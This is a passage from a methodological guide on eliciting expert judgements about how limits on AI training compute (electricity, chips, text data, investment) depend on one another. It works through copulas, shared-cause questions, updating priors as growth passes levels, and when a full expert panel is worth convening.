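An answer of 50% means no link, and 100% means that whenever electricity is above its median, chips are too. An answer below 50% means that a high value of one makes a high value of the other less likely. According to the guide, the experts in the nuclear study quickly became comfortable with this kind of question.

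To use the answer in a simulation, the analyst needs a copula, the rule that links the inputs' percentiles. With the normal (Gaussian) copula that Epoch AI used, an answer of p implies a correlation of

ρ = sin(π(p − 1/2))

An answer of 2/3 gives a correlation of 0.5, and an answer of 80% gives 0.81.

An expert's estimate of how likely one quantity is to exceed its median if another does gives little information about how the two are linked at their extremes. Under a normal copula with a correlation of 0.8, that probability is 80%, but the probability that one exceeds its 95% quantile if the other does is only 49%. A reverse Clayton copula, which links high values more tightly, can have the same overall strength of dependence and give 81% and 79% for these two probabilities.

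It therefore helps to ask about high values as well. Aspinall (2013), in *Expert Elicitation Research Topics*, describes questions about the Greenland ice sheet, which loses ice as meltwater runoff and as discharge into the sea. Experts were asked for the chance that discharge would be above its median if runoff was above its median, and then the same for the 95% quantiles. Aspinall represented some of one expert's answers with normal copulas and others with reverse Clayton copulas.

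Experts on a panel usually have different medians, so their answers refer to different events and the analyst can't simply average them. In their guide, Cooke and Goossens solve this by fitting a joint distribution for each expert, working out the probability each distribution implies for the panel's combined medians, and averaging those probabilities. Asking everyone a question about the same level would be simpler, for example, "If electricity allows 10^30 FLOP, what is the chance that chips do too?"

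### Asking about a shared cause

Cooke and Goossens call dependence "lumpy" when one factor switches others on or off. Their example is the corrosion of underground pipes, which depends on an unknown soil type. They advise asking experts for the probability of each soil type and then for the corrosion rate in each.

For AI ceilings, the shared cause could be investment. Suppose an expert gives a 60% chance that investment stays high. Each of four limits then has a 70% chance of allowing 10^30 FLOP, compared with 20% if investment falls. Each limit has a 50% chance overall (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2). If investment is the only link, the chance that all four allow the run is

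0.6 × 0.7⁴ + 0.4 × 0.2⁴ = 14%

This is more than twice the 6% for independent limits. The expert never has to think about a correlation, and readers can see why the limits are linked. One question about investment can also replace many questions about pairs of ceilings, since four ceilings form six pairs and ten form 45.

### How well experts judge dependence

The evidence on which question works best is mixed. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reviews the research and 53 case studies. In an experiment by Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, business students judged how closely pairs such as height and weight, or a share price and a stock index, were related. Asking directly for a correlation gave the most accurate answers of the six methods. Asking for conditional probabilities came fourth, and asking for the probability that two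 things both happen came last.

Other researchers cited in the review consider direct questions about correlations unreliable, and one study found that even trained statisticians had difficulty with them. Among fourteen experts on air pollution in Alabama, the three most accurate had stated correlations directly, but those who answered conditional questions were more accurate on average. The two groups worked with different versions of the model, which may explain the difference. Seven years after the review, Rongen and Morales Napoles (2024) still found no consensus on the best method.

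They propose asking about concordance instead. For height and weight, the question would be how likely the taller of two random people is to also be the heavier. This works for people, floods or power stations, but the conditional question is better for a one-off quantity such as the electricity ceiling for 2035, which has no population to draw from.

Experts can also give correlations that can't all be true. If text and electricity have a correlation of 0.9, and so do electricity and chips, then the correlation between text and chips must be at least 0.62. An expert who says 0.3 has to change at least one of the three figures. Software can adjust them, but the expert should check that the adjusted set still matches their view.

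People who give good ranges for single quantities may be poor judges of dependence. Hanea and Nane cite a couple of studies in which the two skills were negatively related. In a study of how rainfall amounts relate to storm duration, the best experts on single quantities were not the best on dependence. An organiser therefore shouldn't reuse weights from seed questions about single quantities to combine judgements about dependence.

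The rainfall study used a separate score, equal to 1 minus a measure of the distance between the expert's copula and one based on real data. Werner and colleagues report that a combination weighted by this score did better than the individual experts. For an AI panel, suitable seed questions could cover how closely past growth in chip shipments followed past growth in data-centre power. Without such questions, equal weights are safer.

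### Limits that developers may get around

Synthetic text or training across several sites may remove a limit, so a single distribution that treats the limit as certain to bind will be too pessimistic. The prior should be a mixture, with probability q that the limit binds and 1 − q that it doesn't:

P(limit allows x) = (1 − q) + q × P(K > x, if it binds)

In the earlier example, an expert gave a 60% chance that a shortage of text would bind, with a median of 10^29 FLOP and a 90% quantile of 10^31 if it did. If the exponent follows a bell curve, a binding limit has a 26% chance of being above 10^30. The overall chance that text allows a run of 10^30 is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.26, or 56%. If electricity independently allows that run with probability 50%, the chance that both do is 28%. A forecaster who ignored the possibility of substitution would get 0.26 × 0.5, or 13%.

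In a simulation, the computer draws whether each limit binds, then draws a level for each one that does, and uses the lowest as the ceiling. At least one limit, such as the total budget, should always bind, or some simulated runs will grow forever. The draws may also need to be correlated. For example, if synthetic text removes the data limit, developers will use chips and electricity to produce it, and so could reach those limits sooner.

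Some substitutes raise a limit without removing it. Epoch AI estimated that a single campus could have 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, enough for 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Its electricity range for a network of sites across the United States is 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP. If both ranges are 80% intervals, the chance of having enough power for 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 16% on one campus and 50% across the network. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that training across many sites will work would put the overall chance at 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 16%, or 43%.

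Epoch AI also expected data links between the sites to support 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP, which suggests that they are less of a problem than power.

### When growth passes part of the range

If developers complete a run of x₀ FLOP, every ceiling below x₀ was wrong. The forecaster removes that part of the prior and scales up the rest:

P(K > x, given K > x₀) = P(K > x) / P(K > x₀)

Suppose the prior for the ceiling is uniform in the exponent from 10^28 to 10^32 FLOP, with a median of 10^30. Once growth passes 10^29 without slowing, the range narrows to between 10^29 and 10^32, and the median rises to 10^30.5, or about 3 × 10^30. The chance of a ceiling above 10^31 rises from one quarter to one third.

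The update doesn't change the relative odds of the levels that remain. A ceiling between 10^30 and 10^31 is as likely as one between 10^31 and 10^32 both before and after the run, because unhindered growth is almost no evidence about where a more distant ceiling lies. So the shape of the original prior still matters, and more so with every level that growth passes. The table compares the uniform prior with the normal and Student t curves from the section on elicitation, both with 10% and 90% quantiles of 10^28 and 10^32.

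| Growth has passed | Median ceiling, uniform | Median ceiling, normal | Median ceiling, Student t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^29 | 10^30.5 | 10^30.5 | 10^30.4 |
| 10^31 | 10^31.5 | 10^31.8 | 10^31.8 |
| 10^33 | None | 10^33.4 | 10^34.0 |

The three priors give nearly the same answers until growth leaves the range the forecaster thought likely. At 10^33, the normal curve still puts the ceiling only about half an order of magnitude away, while the Student t allows ten times more growth.

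The uniform prior gives no result at 10^33 because it assigned zero probability to everything above 10^32. The formula then divides zero by zero, and more evidence cannot fix this. The remedy is Cromwell's rule, which is to give zero probability only to what is logically impossible. Statisticians named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 asked the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it might be mistaken.

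A small reserve of probability above the main range is enough. Suppose the forecaster spreads 95% of the probability from 10^28 to 10^32 and the other 5% from 10^32 to 10^36. When growth passes 10^31, the probability that the ceiling lies above 10^32 rises to 17%, and when growth passes 10^32, it rises to 100%. Forethought's hard stop at 16 orders of magnitude for software needs such a reserve, as do the end points that Cooke's method sets from the panel's own answers.

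With a mixture, the forecaster also has to update the probability that the limit binds at all. In the text example, a run that passes 10^29 FLOP rules out half of the cases where the limit binds and none of the others, so the probability that text will ever bind falls from 60% to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4), or 43%. After a run passes 10^30, it falls to 28%. If the developer passed 10^29 by training mainly on synthetic text, the probability should fall further, because this is direct evidence that the substitute works.

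### When growth slows

Slower growth is much weaker evidence of where a ceiling lies than a level already passed. A nearby ceiling would slow growth, but so would disappointing sales, higher interest rates or a decision to spend more compute on serving customers. The forecaster has to compare how likely the slowdown is under each explanation.

In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 25% chance that the ceiling is within a factor of ten of today's largest run. The forecaster also gives growth an 80% chance of slowing over the next year if the ceiling is that close, and a 40% chance if it isn't. If growth does slow, the odds of a nearby ceiling double from 1:3 to 2:3, because a slowdown is twice as likely with a nearby ceiling. The probability rises from 25% to 40%, so the ceiling is still probably further away.

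Prices can help separate the explanations. If supply is the problem, chips and electricity should become more expensive and waiting times longer. If demand has fallen, prices should fall and some chips should stand idle. A slowdown with rising prices might be six times as likely under a nearby supply ceiling as under a distant one, which would raise the probability of the nearby ceiling from 25% to 67%. But prices don't help with a limit on what investors will pay, because that limit works by reducing demand.

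### Deciding whether to convene a panel

Before organising an elicitation, a forecaster can run the model with the ceiling at the low and high ends of a rough range. The range should be wide, since first guesses tend to be too narrow. If the forecast hardly changes, or the change wouldn't affect anyone's decision, a rough prior is good enough. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, advise identifying the key uncertainties before starting a study, because measuring an uncertainty that barely affects the outcome may not be worth the effort.

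How much the choice of ceiling matters depends on the date of the forecast. Training xAI's Grok 3 took an estimated 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and at fourfold annual growth the largest run in 2028 would take about 2.6 × 10^28. On a logistic curve, a ceiling of 10^30 would slow growth at that point by only about 3%, so an agency planning for 2028 doesn't need a panel to choose between ceilings of 10^30 and 10^32. By 2035 the trend would reach about 4 × 10^32, above both ceilings, and the same choice would change the forecast by nearly a factor of 100.

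A forecaster combining several ceilings can leave out one at a time. The next table shows the results for Epoch AI's four limits, assuming they are independent.

| Limit left out | Chance that 2 × 10^29 FLOP is possible in 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Latency | 32% |
| Data | 40% |
| Chips | 41% |
| Electricity | 65% |

For this question, a panel on electricity could change the answer a lot, but a panel on latency would be a waste of money. The order of usefulness might differ for a run of 10^31 FLOP, so the forecaster has to repeat the test for each milestone.

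The experts also need relevant knowledge. Colson and Cooke, citing the risk analyst Granger Morgan, warn that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on behaviour. Ceilings set by investors' willingness to pay are one such case, so it may be better to run the model under several spending scenarios than to ask a panel for one distribution.

If a ceiling passes these tests, published guidance gives an idea of the work involved:

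| Item | Guidance or experience | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Panel size | At least 4, preferably 8 | Cooke and Goossens, 1999 guide |
| Panel size | Usually 5 to 10 | Werner and colleagues |
| Seed questions | At least 10 for each subfield, typically 10 to 30 | Cooke and Goossens, 1999 guide |
| Seed questions | At least 15, compared with 8 to 10 in older advice | Hanea and Nane |
| Interview with each expert | 2 to 3 hours, at most 4 | Cooke and Goossens, 1999 guide |
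| Training | Typically 2 days in the nuclear study | Cooke and Goossens, 1999 guide |
| Total work | 1 to 3 person-months for most studies | Cooke and Goossens, 2008 review |

Eight experts would spend 20 working days in total if each had two days of training and a half-day interview. One panel covering text, electricity, chips and money would need at least 40 seed questions under the 1999 guide, too many for one comfortable session. Separate panels would be easier on each expert but would need more experts, which is another reason to choose one or two ceilings that matter.

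Some ways of eliciting estimates take less effort than a full expert panel. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin, 2024) describes courses for the European Food Safety Authority that taught a semi-formal method alongside the Sheffield, Delphi and Cooke protocols. An existing working group can use any of these methods. For a moderately important ceiling, a forecaster could ask two or three specialists for quantiles and the chance that the limit binds, and record their reasons. If the model's output turns out to be sensitive to their disagreement, the forecaster can still convene a full panel, using questions whose wording has already been tested.
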